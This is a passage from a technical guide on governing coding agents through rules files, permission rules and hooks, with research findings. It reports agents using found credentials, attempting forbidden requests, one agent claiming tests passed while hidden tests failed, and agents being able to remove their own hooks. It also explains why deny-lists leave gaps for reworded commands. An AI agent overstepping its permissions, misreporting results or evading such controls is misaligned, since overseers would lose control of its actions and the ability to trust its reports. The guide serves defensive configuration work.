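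Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of supplying AGENTS.md, including giving the agent the whole file and giving it only a hint to look things up. Dhuri summarises the outcome as no measurable difference to correctness, which agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' findings on task success.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on 58 programming tasks that it had solved in one or two of three earlier attempts. It solved 50.0% of the tasks without rules, and 63.8% with either a carefully chosen set of rules or rules files drawn at random from GitHub. Rules written for other kinds of software and rules with their sentences shuffled also helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that almost any relevant-looking instructions make the model work more carefully.

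The evidence that the rules helped at all is weaker than it looks. Taken individually, none of the seven sets of rules did statistically significantly better than no rules. Zhang and colleagues rely on the fact that all seven came out ahead, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But all seven were compared with the same single run without rules, so if that run scored low by chance, every set of rules would look good. In their next experiment, the no-rules score on the same 58 tasks averaged 60.3% over three runs. Four of the seven sets scored below that average, one matched it and two scored slightly above it.

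With that correction, the studies' findings are closer than their titles suggest. Agents act on rules files, but no study here gives strong evidence that an ordinary file makes them solve more tasks. However, a benchmark that counts passing tests doesn't measure much of what users want from rules, such as using the team's preferred package manager or leaving a colleague's code alone.

### Why prohibitions may help more than advice

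Zhang and colleagues also tested individual rules by starting with 18 common ones, removing one at a time and measuring the change on 35 tasks. The three rules that appeared to help were all prohibitions: against refactoring unrelated code, adding dependencies (outside packages that the code needs) and changing unrelated files. The four that appeared to do harm were all positive advice: to read the existing tests, follow the code's style, handle edge cases and preserve compatibility with older versions. The other 11 made little difference.

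They argue that advice gives a capable model extra work on every task, whereas a prohibition matters only when the model is about to do the forbidden thing. A model that can already handle edge cases gains little from a reminder and may spend effort on cases that don't arise in the task. Gloaguen and colleagues observed extra searching and testing, which fits this explanation. A prohibition can also supply information that training can't, such as how much change a particular team will accept.

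Zhang and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. The rule against refactoring made a difference of seven tasks out of 35, but the other two helpful rules made differences of only three and two. If a rule must shift the result by at least ten points to count as helpful or harmful, the split between prohibitions and advice is no longer significant. When they tested one rule at a time, they also found evidence against the pattern, because the prohibition on new dependencies was among the most damaging rules. With that rule, the agent failed four of 17 tasks it had previously solved, though chance alone would explain about two failures.

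The benchmark may also have favoured prohibitions. Its tasks are bug fixes that a small change can solve, so a rule that keeps changes small is likely to help. Tasks that require a broad redesign might give the opposite result.

Models don't seem to obey prohibitions much better than other rules. In Huang and colleagues' data, models broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or limited something and 23.8% of those that required something. If prohibitions do help more, it is more likely because they take the agent less work to follow.

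### One file, four agents

Dhuri's experiment, published in November 2026, tested newer agents. It examined both how a rules file affects the work and whether it keeps an agent from taking forbidden actions, two questions that the other studies had treated separately. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model worked on small web applications that Dhuri had built, 20 for Claude Code and 12 or 13 for each of the others. Each task had three steps, and hidden tests checked the result. Dhuri archived the predictions and analysis code before the run and turned off the agents' permission prompts to study the rules file on its own.

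Dhuri ran every task with no file, with a 278-word rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length that contained no checkable rule. Dhuri expected the rules file to reduce certain bugs, such as unsafe database queries, but the agents wrote none of those bugs under any condition, so the file could not reduce them. The hidden tests gave a clearer result.

| Agent | Tests passed, no file | Tests passed, rules file | Tests passed, neutral file |
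|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Gemini CLI's averages cover slightly different sets of applications. On matching applications, the rules file made no difference to Gemini CLI's average, and the two agents other than Gemini CLI and Codex CLI each lost less than 2.5 points.

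Codex CLI's loss came from two conflicting rules. One required an idempotency key for any operation that a client might repeat, such as a payment. This key is a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The other rule required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. In six of its 12 applications, Codex CLI made the key mandatory for operations where the task had not specified one, so its code rejected the hidden tests' requests, which had no key.

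In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported the task complete with all tests passing but failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its own tests did pass, because it had written them to include the key. Those 11 steps come from only four applications, since a mistake in the first step carried over into later ones.

Dhuri wrote the rules, the tasks and the tests, and had not planned the clash. The file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, so Codex CLI's reading is defensible. Each combination of agent, application and file ran only once, so the result is little evidence of how often Codex CLI makes such mistakes. It does show that the same sentence can be harmless with three agents and damaging with a fourth. It also complicates the case for prohibitions. The damaging rule was a positive instruction, as Zhang and colleagues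 would predict, but the file also had a rule against inventing scope, and that did not prevent the damage.

Clashes like this are probably common in real projects. Cai and colleagues cite a study by dos Santos and colleagues that lists conflicting instructions among six recurring faults in rules files.

In the second half of the experiment, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode had opportunities to cross four kinds of boundary: a service that refused a request while a forbidden alternative was available, a shortcut that would destroy data, an instruction planted in material the agent had to read, and an invented software package that a project file recommended. For these tests, the rules file had an extra line forbidding the action in question. For the first three kinds, Dhuri also built a gate, a filter that blocked and recorded forbidden requests without using a model.

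Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without a file and twice with the rules file. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked every one.

These numbers can't show whether the rules file made a difference. Dhuri had planned to run the no-file and rules-file conditions both with and without the gate, but a mistake in the launch script left the gate on in every run. No forbidden request could get through, with or without the rules file. Only the neutral file was tested without the gate. In 7 of those 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the test service, which itself refused three of them. There are no ungated runs with the rules file to compare with this result.

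The number of attempts could still have been informative, but there were too few runs. Each condition had 15 runs per boundary, and Dhuri's published plan required at least 20 before drawing any conclusion. With no successful crossings in 15 runs in either condition, the true rates could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in either direction.

The one hint that the text had some effect comes from the tasks with a destructive shortcut. Without a file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs. With the neutral file, it did so in four of five. The rules file forbade the agent to use credentials it had not been given for the task. With that file, no found token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove anything and plans a further study.

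### What a rules file is good for

How far a user can rely on a rules file depends on how much harm a single violation would do. Suppose a model follows a rule 98% of the time, well above the rates measured by McMillan and by Huang and colleagues, and that a long session offers 100 independent occasions to break it. The chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That may be acceptable for a rule about comment style, since somebody can fix the comment, but to protect a live database the user needs a control that does not rely on the model.

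Many instructions, however, can only be given in prose. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the prohibition that made the largest difference was against refactoring unrelated code. A permission rule can recognise a command by its opening words, but no pattern can determine whether a change is related to the task. That depends on what the user asked for and how the code fits together, and the model has access to both. The same goes for a request to keep an explanation short enough for a beginner, or to ask before making a decision the team would want to discuss.

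Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the file to what the agent could not learn from the project itself, such as unusual conventions. Dhuri's clash suggests that a rule should also state where it stops applying. If the idempotency rule had covered only the operations named in a task, Codex CLI would have had no reason to add the key elsewhere.

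## Permission rules and deny-lists

Permission rules allow, deny or require user approval for tool calls that match a pattern. They are the simplest enforced control because writing one takes no programming. But a pattern can express only a small part of what people ask of their agents, and a list of forbidden commands leaves gaps no matter how long it is.

### Writing a pattern

In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and usually adds a pattern in parentheses. `Bash` stands for shell commands, `Read` and `Edit` for files, and `WebFetch` for web pages. These examples use the syntax in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* and its later revisions:

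| Rule | What it matches |
|---|---|
| `Bash(npm test)` | That exact command |
| `Bash(git log *)` | `git log`, alone or followed by anything else |
| `Read(.env)` | Any file named `.env` in the current folder or below it |
| `Read(~/Documents/*.pdf)` | PDF files directly inside the user's Documents folder |
| `Edit(/docs/**)` | Everything in the project's `docs` folder, if the rule is in the project's settings |
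| `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` | Pages on example.com, but not on its subdomains |
| `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)` | Pages on the subdomains, but not on example.com itself |

Small differences in notation change what a rule covers. An asterisk in a command stands for any text, including spaces, so `Bash(git log *)` covers one Git command and `Bash(git *)` covers all of them. A path that begins with a single slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file holds the rule. A path that starts from the top of the disk needs two slashes. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `/secrets/**` in a user's personal settings protects a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own configuration folder, not the one in the project.

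A deny rule that names a tool without a pattern hides the tool from the model. If the rule has a pattern, the model can still call the tool, but the harness blocks matching calls.

Codex compares whole words instead of characters. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a pattern is a list such as `["gh", "pr", "view"]`, and a command matches if it begins with those words in that order. The possible decisions are allow, prompt and forbidden, and they apply to commands that Codex tries to run outside its sandbox. Users can attach examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these when it loads the rules. A separate command shows how a rule file would treat a given command, which is useful because a mistaken pattern may look correct but never match.

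### When several rules match

A user may want the harness to ask before running any Git command except `git status`, which only reports what has changed. Writing an ask rule for `git *` and an allow rule for `git status *` achieves this in some harnesses but not in others.

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. If a user writes an ask rule for all Git commands and an allow rule for `git status`, Claude Code still asks before every `git status`. The user would do better to write ask rules only for the Git commands that need confirmation, such as `git push`. Because of the same order, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule.

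Codex also asks in this case, because it applies the strictest matching decision. Docker's agent checks allow rules before ask rules, so it runs `git status` without asking. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, the last matching rule applies, so the result depends on whether the allow rule or the ask rule comes last. Gemini CLI lets the user give each rule a numeric priority, as Google's *Policy engine* describes.

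A broad allow rule at the end of an OpenCode list cancels a deny rule above it, whereas in Claude Code the deny rule takes precedence regardless of order. Anyone who copies rules from one tool to another should therefore test them again.

The tools also differ in what they do when the user has written no rule about an action. In Claude Code, it depends on the session's permission mode. OpenCode normally runs the action. Its stated fallback is to ask, but every agent starts with a built-in rule that allows everything, and another that makes it ask before reading `.env` files, which often contain passwords.

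### Several commands in one line

Agents often join commands on one line, for example to run the tests and commit the work if they pass. Claude Code splits the line at the joining operators and checks each part separately. The line runs without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or is on a built-in list of read-only commands. If any part matches a deny rule, Claude Code blocks the whole line. In Manual mode, it prompts the user for approval if it can't fully parse a command or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

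Codex splits a script into separate commands only if it is a simple chain of commands made up of plain words. If the script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex judges it as a single command, so an allow rule for one part does not approve the rest. OpenCode returns an error when its scanner can't safely analyse a command.

Claude Code also applies the same pattern more broadly in a deny rule than in an allow rule. As a deny rule, `Read(secrets/**)` covers folders of that name at any depth, but as an allow rule it covers only the top-level one. If a file is a symbolic link, an allow rule must match both the link and its target, while a deny rule needs to match only one of them. A downloaded project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, but its allow rules take effect only after the user confirms that they trust the folder. In doubtful cases, Claude Code is therefore more likely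 to interrupt the user than to let an action through.

### Four tool calls under one set of rules

The developer who wants to approve every release of a JavaScript package could put these rules in the project's settings file for Claude Code:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)", "WebFetch(domain:docs.npmjs.com)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(npm publish *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(.env)"]
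  }
}
```

The agent then makes four ordinary tool calls. It runs the tests, runs a line that publishes the package if the tests pass, tries to read a settings file in a subfolder, and fetches a page from nodejs.org. The outcome depends on the rules and on the permission mode:

| Tool call | Matching rule | Manual | Auto | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Allow | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
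| `npm test && npm publish` | Ask, for the second part | Asks | Asks | Refuses | Asks |
| Read `config/.env` | Deny | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Fetch a page from nodejs.org | None | Asks | Classifier decides | Refuses | Runs |

The test command in the first call matches the allow rule exactly. The harness splits the line in the second call, and the publish command matches the ask rule, so permission to run tests does not extend to publishing. The third call fails because a bare file name in a deny rule matches at any depth. No rule covers nodejs.org, so the fourth call is the only one whose outcome depends on the mode alone.

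In manual mode, the agent asks the user about edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, most reads and edits inside the project run without the classifier's review. The `dontAsk` mode denies any action that would otherwise prompt the user, which suits unattended runs. The `bypassPermissions` mode removes nearly all prompts, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it only for isolated containers and virtual machines. An ask rule still triggers a prompt in this mode. The `acceptEdits` mode allows file edits without prompts, and the `plan` mode blocks edits until the user approves a plan.

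The mode affects allow rules more than deny rules. Allow rules make no difference in `bypassPermissions`, since nearly everything runs anyway. In auto mode, Anthropic disables allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every shell command, because the riskiest calls would otherwise skip the classifier. A narrow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` still applies. Deny rules apply in all six modes, except that a mod (a kind of add-on that the user installs) can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. A mod can't do this if the machine has managed settings or the user has signed in through a Team or Enterprise plan.

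### How many written rules a pattern can express

The publishing rule translates well into a pattern, but most security rules developers write do not. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often Claude Code had a built-in control for a security rule in a developer's CLAUDE.md.

Yan collected 481 public files through GitHub's code search in August 2026. A program split them into lines and sentences and kept the 4,661 that contained words such as "must", "never" or "do not". Claude Sonnet 5 marked 870 of these as security rules, meaning that breaking them could, for instance, expose data, interrupt a system or skip a required approval. It then classified each rule by whether a permission rule, a permission mode or a sandbox setting could enforce it without added code. Hooks did not count, because they require someone to write code or leave the decision to another model.

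The model found a match for 144 of the 870 rules (16.6%). Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 lines without seeing the model's answers. Under the strict standard, a control had to cover the whole rule, including the action, its target, any condition and who must approve, without also blocking many safe actions. Yan estimates that 4.4% of the retrieved security rules had such a control (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). The estimate was 14.3% under one practitioner's looser labels, which accepted a control that could at least target the right command, path or domain.

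Most of the difference comes from partial matches, which the model tended to accept. Yan had told it to count doubtful cases as matches, and only 35% of its matches passed the strict check. The rest failed for four reasons.

Some rules depend on a condition. One file included an instruction to run `npm publish` only when cutting a release, but a permission rule applies to every publication, whether or not a release is due. Other rules concern content. "Never commit secrets" restricts what a commit contains, but a pattern is matched only against the command that makes it. Some rules depend on meaning or on the state of a system, such as a rule that the backend may read a certain database field but never write to it, a distinction that no file path corresponds to. Others restrict the flow of data. A rule that only calls to a language model's API may leave the network depends on the purpose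 of the traffic, which a list of permitted domains does not express.

The strict figure understates how useful permission rules are. An ask rule for `npm publish` fails Yan's test because it also fires when the developer is publishing a release, but releases are rare, and most developers would accept an extra prompt that takes a few seconds to answer. Ask rules work badly for secrets in commits, because the harness would have to prompt the user at every commit and the user would still have to find the secret.

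Yan's estimate covers only the rules that the program retrieved. A practitioner who read 50 complete files found 95 security rules, of which the program had caught 63 (66.3%). The missed rules included plain statements with none of the signal words, and nobody knows whether they match built-in controls at the same rate. The sample also leans towards small, new projects, and 58% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. On a second collection of CLAUDE.md files, the model's own figure was 25.1% instead of 16.6%, though no person checked it. A match means only that a suitable control exists, not that the project has switched it on.

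The model also recorded why each of the remaining rules had no match. It classified 446 rules, or 51.3% of all 870, as checkable by added code, such as a hook or a scanner for secrets. It classified another 20.8% as needing open-ended judgement and 11.4% as depending on information unavailable to the harness. Yan treats these shares as exploratory because no person verified them. The model had greatly overestimated what built-in controls could do, and it may have overestimated added code just as much.

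A rule's wording did not show whether it had a matching control. By the model's count, 23% of rules with "never" and 19% of those with "do not" had one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Yan calls CLAUDE.md a "write-only channel" because a developer who writes a security rule there gets no sign of whether anything will enforce it, and may wrongly assume that something does.

In auto mode, according to Anthropic, a classifier can read CLAUDE.md and blocks actions that go against a limit the user has stated in the conversation. It may therefore provide a second check on instructions that no pattern can express. But the classifier is also a model, and a limit stated in conversation can be lost when the harness summarises old messages, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

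### Why a list of forbidden commands stays incomplete

A pattern leaves gaps even when it seems to express a rule perfectly, such as "never publish this package". It matches the text of a command, but the user wants to prevent an effect. Different programs, options and scripts can produce that effect, so the user cannot list every command that would cause it.

Let *E* be the set of all commands that would cause the unwanted effect, and *D* the set of commands that the deny-list matches. The list leaves open

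*E \ D*, the commands that cause the effect but match no pattern.

Each new deny pattern blocks more commands, but the user can't list every command that could have the unwanted effect, because new ones appear whenever somebody installs a program or adds a script to the project. Broader patterns can cover nearly all of these commands, but they also block many harmless ones. Denying every shell command would prevent the agent from causing the effect through the shell, but it would also prevent the agent from running the tests.

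Rules for files and domains have a similar limit. Both cover the harness's own tools, and file rules also cover the shell commands the harness recognises, but neither covers every program that can open a file or reach a website. Yan cites a 2026 review by Rashidi that rated most command deny-lists shipped with products as fragile. Anthropic says that a command rule in its own product "isn't a security boundary around the program".

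Deny-lists are still useful because most mishaps don't involve an attempt to evade the rules. An agent that misunderstands a request will usually write the command in its ordinary form, which the rule matches. Course slides from UT Austin describe such patterns as "guardrails against accidents". To prevent an effect entirely, the user needs a control that blocks it however the command is written, such as an operating-system limit on network access.

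### Allow-lists and the cost of asking

With an allow-list, the user names the commands that may run, and the harness asks about or refuses everything else, so a dangerous command that nobody foresaw does not run without approval. If *A* is the set of allowed commands and *E* is the set of commands that can cause the unwanted effect, only commands in *A ∩ E* can cause that effect without the user being asked. The user wrote *A* and can check it line by line, but nobody can check *E* that way.

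An allow-list protects the user only if its entries are narrow. An allow rule checks a command's text, not what the command does when it runs, so a rule that approves any Python program approves almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June, that 5% allowed every command, and that another 43% had similarly broad rules for programs such as Python. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, but even in the second case, almost half of the rule-writers had largely given up the protection of an allow-list.

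Every harmless command outside an allow-list interrupts the user, and an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session. People who must repeatedly approve harmless requests stop reading them closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly all the requests were safe.

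Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. They used Claude Code in a prepared environment, without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. At one point in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through six that testers had refused.

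Testers refused about one in seven dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who approve quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, so real users would probably refuse somewhat more often, but they would have to refuse far more often for prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

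Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for different work. Anthropic has an interest in both results because it made auto mode the default on several plans that same month.

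In a test Anthropic published in March, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the experiment suggests that few people review that carefully for long.

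Another way to avoid approval fatigue is to have the harness refuse unlisted commands instead of asking about them. For an unattended run, Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a session in `dontAsk` mode that may read files and run `npm test`. The harness refuses every unlisted command, however many there are, so nobody needs to stay alert. But the agent can't finish any task that needs a tool the user forgot to list, so this mode suits a nightly test run better than exploratory work.

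The figures support asking rarely in interactive work. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the first shows that users do read and refuse when a question seems worth their time. If an ask rule for `npm publish` triggers a few times a month, users are more likely to read the prompt than if it appeared among a hundred requests to list a folder.

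## Hooks: how a user's script decides on an agent's action

An ask rule for `npm publish` interrupts the developer at every release, even one they have already approved. A hook can avoid this because its script can check, before returning a decision, details such as whether an approval file exists, which branch the agent is on, or what a commit contains.

### One tool call, step by step

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains the mechanism with a hook against `rm -rf`, a command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The user registers such a hook in a Claude Code settings file:

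```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Bash",
      "hooks": [{
        "if": "Bash(rm *)",
        "type": "command",
        "command": "python3",
        "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/block_rm.py"]
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

`PreToolUse` is the event: the moment after the model has requested a tool call and before the harness runs it. The matcher limits the hook to one tool, the `if` condition limits it to certain commands, and the last two lines tell Claude Code which script to start. Anthropic's own script uses the shell's language. This Python version makes the same check:

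```python
import json, sys

call = json.load(sys.stdin)

if "rm -rf" in call["tool_input"]["command"]:
    print(json.dumps({"hookSpecificOutput": {
        "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
        "permissionDecision": "deny",
        "permissionDecisionReason":
            "This project forbids forced deletion. Ask the user to do it."
    }}))
```

Suppose the model now requests `rm -rf /tmp/build`.

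1. The `PreToolUse` event fires, as it does before nearly every tool call.
2. Claude Code compares the matcher with the name of the tool. Both are `Bash`, so the hook stays in play.
3. Claude Code checks the `if` condition, which uses the same notation as a permission rule. The command begins with `rm`, so it matches. If the model had requested `npm test`, the process would end here and the script would never start.
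4. Claude Code starts the script and passes it a description of the call in JSON, a text format for structured data.
5. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints its decision, also in JSON.
6. Claude Code cancels the call and gives the model the reason.

The input in step 4, without a few identifiers, looks like this:

```json
{
  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop",
  "permission_mode": "default",
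  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "rm -rf /tmp/build" },
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse"
}
```

The script's output in step 5 is:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "This project forbids forced deletion. Ask the user to do it."
  }
}
```

The model reads the reason, so it helps if the reason says what to do instead. When Sharma and colleagues tested a hook against outdated package versions, the agents read its message and usually corrected the version on a later try.

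Mistakes in the matcher are easy to miss because a hook that never fires produces no error. A matcher containing only letters, digits and a few simple characters must match the tool's name exactly, including capitalization. Any other character turns it into a regular expression, a search pattern that can match anywhere in the name, so `Edit.*` also matches the tool `NotebookEdit`. For an outside server called "memory", the matcher `mcp__memory` matches none of the tools, while `mcp__memory__.*` matches all of them. On a Windows machine without Git Bash, Claude Code runs commands through PowerShell, so a hook that matches only `Bash` never runs. The `/hooks` command lists the hooks Claude Code has loaded, but the surest test is to ask the agent to do something the hook should block.

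### Blocking, approving and staying silent

Every program returns a number when it ends, called its exit code. Before a tool call, Claude Code interprets a script's exit code and output as follows:

| What the script does | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| Exits with code 0 and prints nothing | Treats the call as if there were no hook |
| Exits with code 0 and prints a JSON decision | Applies the decision |
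| Exits with code 2 | Blocks the call and gives the model the script's error message |
| Exits with any other code and prints no valid JSON | Reports an error and, by default, lets the call go ahead |

The shortest way to write a guard is to have the script print an error message and exit with code 2. Claude Code then blocks the call, even if the script also prints a decision to allow it.

A script can return one of four decisions as JSON. `deny` blocks the call, `ask` makes Claude Code ask the user for permission, and `allow` skips the permission prompt. `defer` is for unattended runs that another program controls. It pauses the agent at the tool call so that the other program can collect an answer and resume the session later.

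Exit code 0 without any output does not approve the call. The *Claude Code Hooks FAQ*, which accompanies a collection of ready-made hooks called cc-safe-setup, summarises the code as "allow", but in manual mode the user still gets the usual prompt afterwards. Only an explicit `allow` skips it, and even that cannot override a deny or ask rule:

| Hook's answer | No rule matches | An ask rule matches | A deny rule matches |
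|---|---|---|---|
| No decision | The permission mode decides | Asks | Refuses |
| `allow` | Runs without a prompt, with a few exceptions | Asks | Refuses |
| `ask` | Asks | Asks | Refuses |
| `deny` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the developer with the JavaScript package keeps the ask rule for `npm publish` and adds a hook that allows approved releases, Claude Code will still ask every time. They have to remove the rule and have the hook return `allow` when it finds an approval on record and `ask` when it doesn't. The hook then also handles the condition in Yan's example, to publish only when cutting a release. But the prompt now depends on the script running properly, whereas the ask rule worked without a script.

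A hook's `deny` holds in every permission mode, including `bypassPermissions`, because `PreToolUse` hooks run before Claude Code checks the mode. Anthropic makes the same exception for mods as for deny rules. In auto mode, a hook's `ask` normally goes to the user instead of the classifier, so users can keep certain decisions for themselves and leave the rest to the classifier.

If several hooks match the same call, Claude Code runs them in parallel, waits for all of them and applies the strictest decision:

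*deny > defer > ask > allow*

One hook's `deny` does not stop other hooks from running. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs every command and another blocks `rm -rf`. When the model requests an `rm -rf` command, Claude Code blocks it, but the first hook still logs it. A hook that sends a message or changes a file would also still run, so a user can't rely on one hook's `deny` to prevent another hook's side effects.

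The *Claude Code Hooks FAQ* contradicts this. It says that hooks in a group run one after another, that the first block prevents the rest from running, and that a project's hooks replace the user's own for the same matcher. According to Anthropic, Claude Code combines hooks from different settings files and doesn't replace any of them. The FAQ may describe an older version. It also recommends an older approval format that uses the word "approve", which Claude Code has deprecated but still accepts before tool calls.

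A hook can also change a call instead of blocking it, such as by adding an option that makes a command only report what it would do. The script returns a complete new set of arguments, and Claude Code checks the new version against its permission rules. If two hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code doesn't merge their changes or guarantee which version will run. In auto mode, Claude Code may refuse a rewritten call because the classifier has reviewed only the original. Blocking the call with a clear reason is usually simpler and informs the model of what has changed.

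### What a hook can still change

Claude Code has 33 events to which users can attach hooks. Exit code 2 stops something on 16 of them. On the others, the action has already happened or Claude Code doesn't let a hook prevent it that way. These seven matter most for controlling an agent:

| Moment | Event | What the hook can do |
|---|---|---|
| A session starts, or resumes after a summary | `SessionStart` | Add text for the model to read |
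| The user submits a request | `UserPromptSubmit` | Block the request or add text to it |
| The model has requested a tool call | `PreToolUse` | Block the call, change it or have Claude Code ask the user |
| Claude Code is about to ask for permission | `PermissionRequest` | Answer for the user |
| A tool call has succeeded | `PostToolUse` | Give the model feedback or change the output it reads |
| The model has finished responding | `Stop` | Send the agent back to work |
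| A settings file changes during the session | `ConfigChange` | Keep the new settings from taking effect |

A hook that runs after a tool call cannot undo the call. If the hook exits with code 2, the model receives its error message along with the tool's result. This works well for catching a style error in a file the agent has just edited, because the agent can fix the file on its next step, but it is too late if the call has already published a package.

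A `Stop` hook can keep the agent working when it is about to end its turn. The model receives the hook's reason as an instruction and continues. An agent that can never meet the hook's condition would work forever, so Claude Code ends the turn if `Stop` hooks have sent the agent back eight times in a row without a tool call in between. Each tool call resets the count, so an agent that keeps trying new fixes could go on for much longer. A well-written script avoids this by checking an input field that shows whether the agent is still working because a hook sent it back, and letting it finish if so.

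A `Stop` hook runs whenever the model finishes a response, even if the response only answers a simple question, so a hook that requires passing tests should first check whether the agent has changed any code. A `Stop` hook does not run if the user interrupts the agent.

A `ConfigChange` hook can prevent edited settings from taking effect in the running session. This helps when a guard depends on a settings file that the agent or another program could edit. Anthropic describes the effect only for the running session, so the edited file may still apply the next time the user starts Claude Code. Neither the user nor the model sees a message about the block. If an administrator changes the managed settings, a hook can record the change but not stop it.

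Some hooks only supply information. A `SessionStart` hook can repeat important rules after Claude Code has summarised a long conversation. Anthropic advises writing such text as statements of fact, such as "This repo uses `bun test`". If the text reads like a command from the system, the model may treat it as attempted manipulation and report it to the user instead of acting on it. If a single piece of text is longer than 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to a file and shows the model only a preview.

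### What users build

The most familiar hooks guard against destructive commands. One command installs the eight safety hooks in cc-safe-setup, which also includes other examples, such as a guard against wiping a database. Like the script above, these hooks compare the text of each shell command with a pattern.

Such a check is fast. The *Claude Code Hooks FAQ* puts the delay at about 5 milliseconds per hook and under 50 for ten, but doesn't describe the measurement method. Even 50 milliseconds per call would add only ten seconds to a session with 200 tool calls. Since Claude Code runs matching hooks in parallel, ten of them should take less time than the sum of their individual delays. A hook that queries a server takes longer, because the agent waits for the answer.

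False blocks are probably the bigger problem, but neither Anthropic nor the FAQ measures them. Anthropic's examples show how easily they happen. The hook in the worked example blocks the deletion of `/tmp/build`, a temporary folder that most developers wouldn't mind losing. Another sample script blocks every command that starts with the letters `rm`, including `rmdir`, which removes only empty folders. Without the `if` condition, the first script would also block a harmless search for the text "rm -rf" in a project's documentation.

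A badly written pattern can block everything. The FAQ's remedy is to run the script by hand on the input for `ls`, which only lists files, and to narrow the pattern if the script blocks it. It makes sense to test the script on a dozen commands the agent uses every day before switching it on.

Hooks that protect files check a path instead of a command. Anthropic gives a script that runs before the editing tools and blocks any path containing `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`. It compares plain text, so it would also block `.env.example`, which many projects use as a template without real passwords and an agent may have good reason to edit. The script also has to convert the backslashes in Windows paths to forward slashes, or the pattern `.git/` would never match them.

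The file-protection hook covers only the editing tools, so the agent can still change files with shell commands. Anthropic recommends adding an `Edit` deny rule for each protected path, which blocks some of those commands, and using a sandbox to limit the rest. An agent that can edit its settings could also remove its own hooks, so the cc-safe-setup collection includes a hook that blocks edits to CLAUDE.md and the settings files.

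Hooks can scan for secrets at several points. A hook on the user's request can catch a password that the user has pasted by accident. A hook before a file edit can look for passwords in the new text, and a hook before `git commit` can scan what the commit would contain. The commit hook addresses the rule "Never commit secrets", which a permission rule cannot enforce. After a tool call, a hook can remove a password from the output before the model reads it, but the command has already run and the monitoring data may still contain the original output.

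*Agentic Software Engineering*, an online handbook for practitioners, suggests removing personal data from a request before it reaches the model. A Claude Code hook cannot do this because it can block a request or add text to it, but not rewrite it. The user has to remove the data and submit the request again. Claude Code may still keep the blocked text on the user's computer, in the session transcript and request history. Scanners also tend to flag made-up passwords in test files, so a project with many of them needs a list of exceptions.

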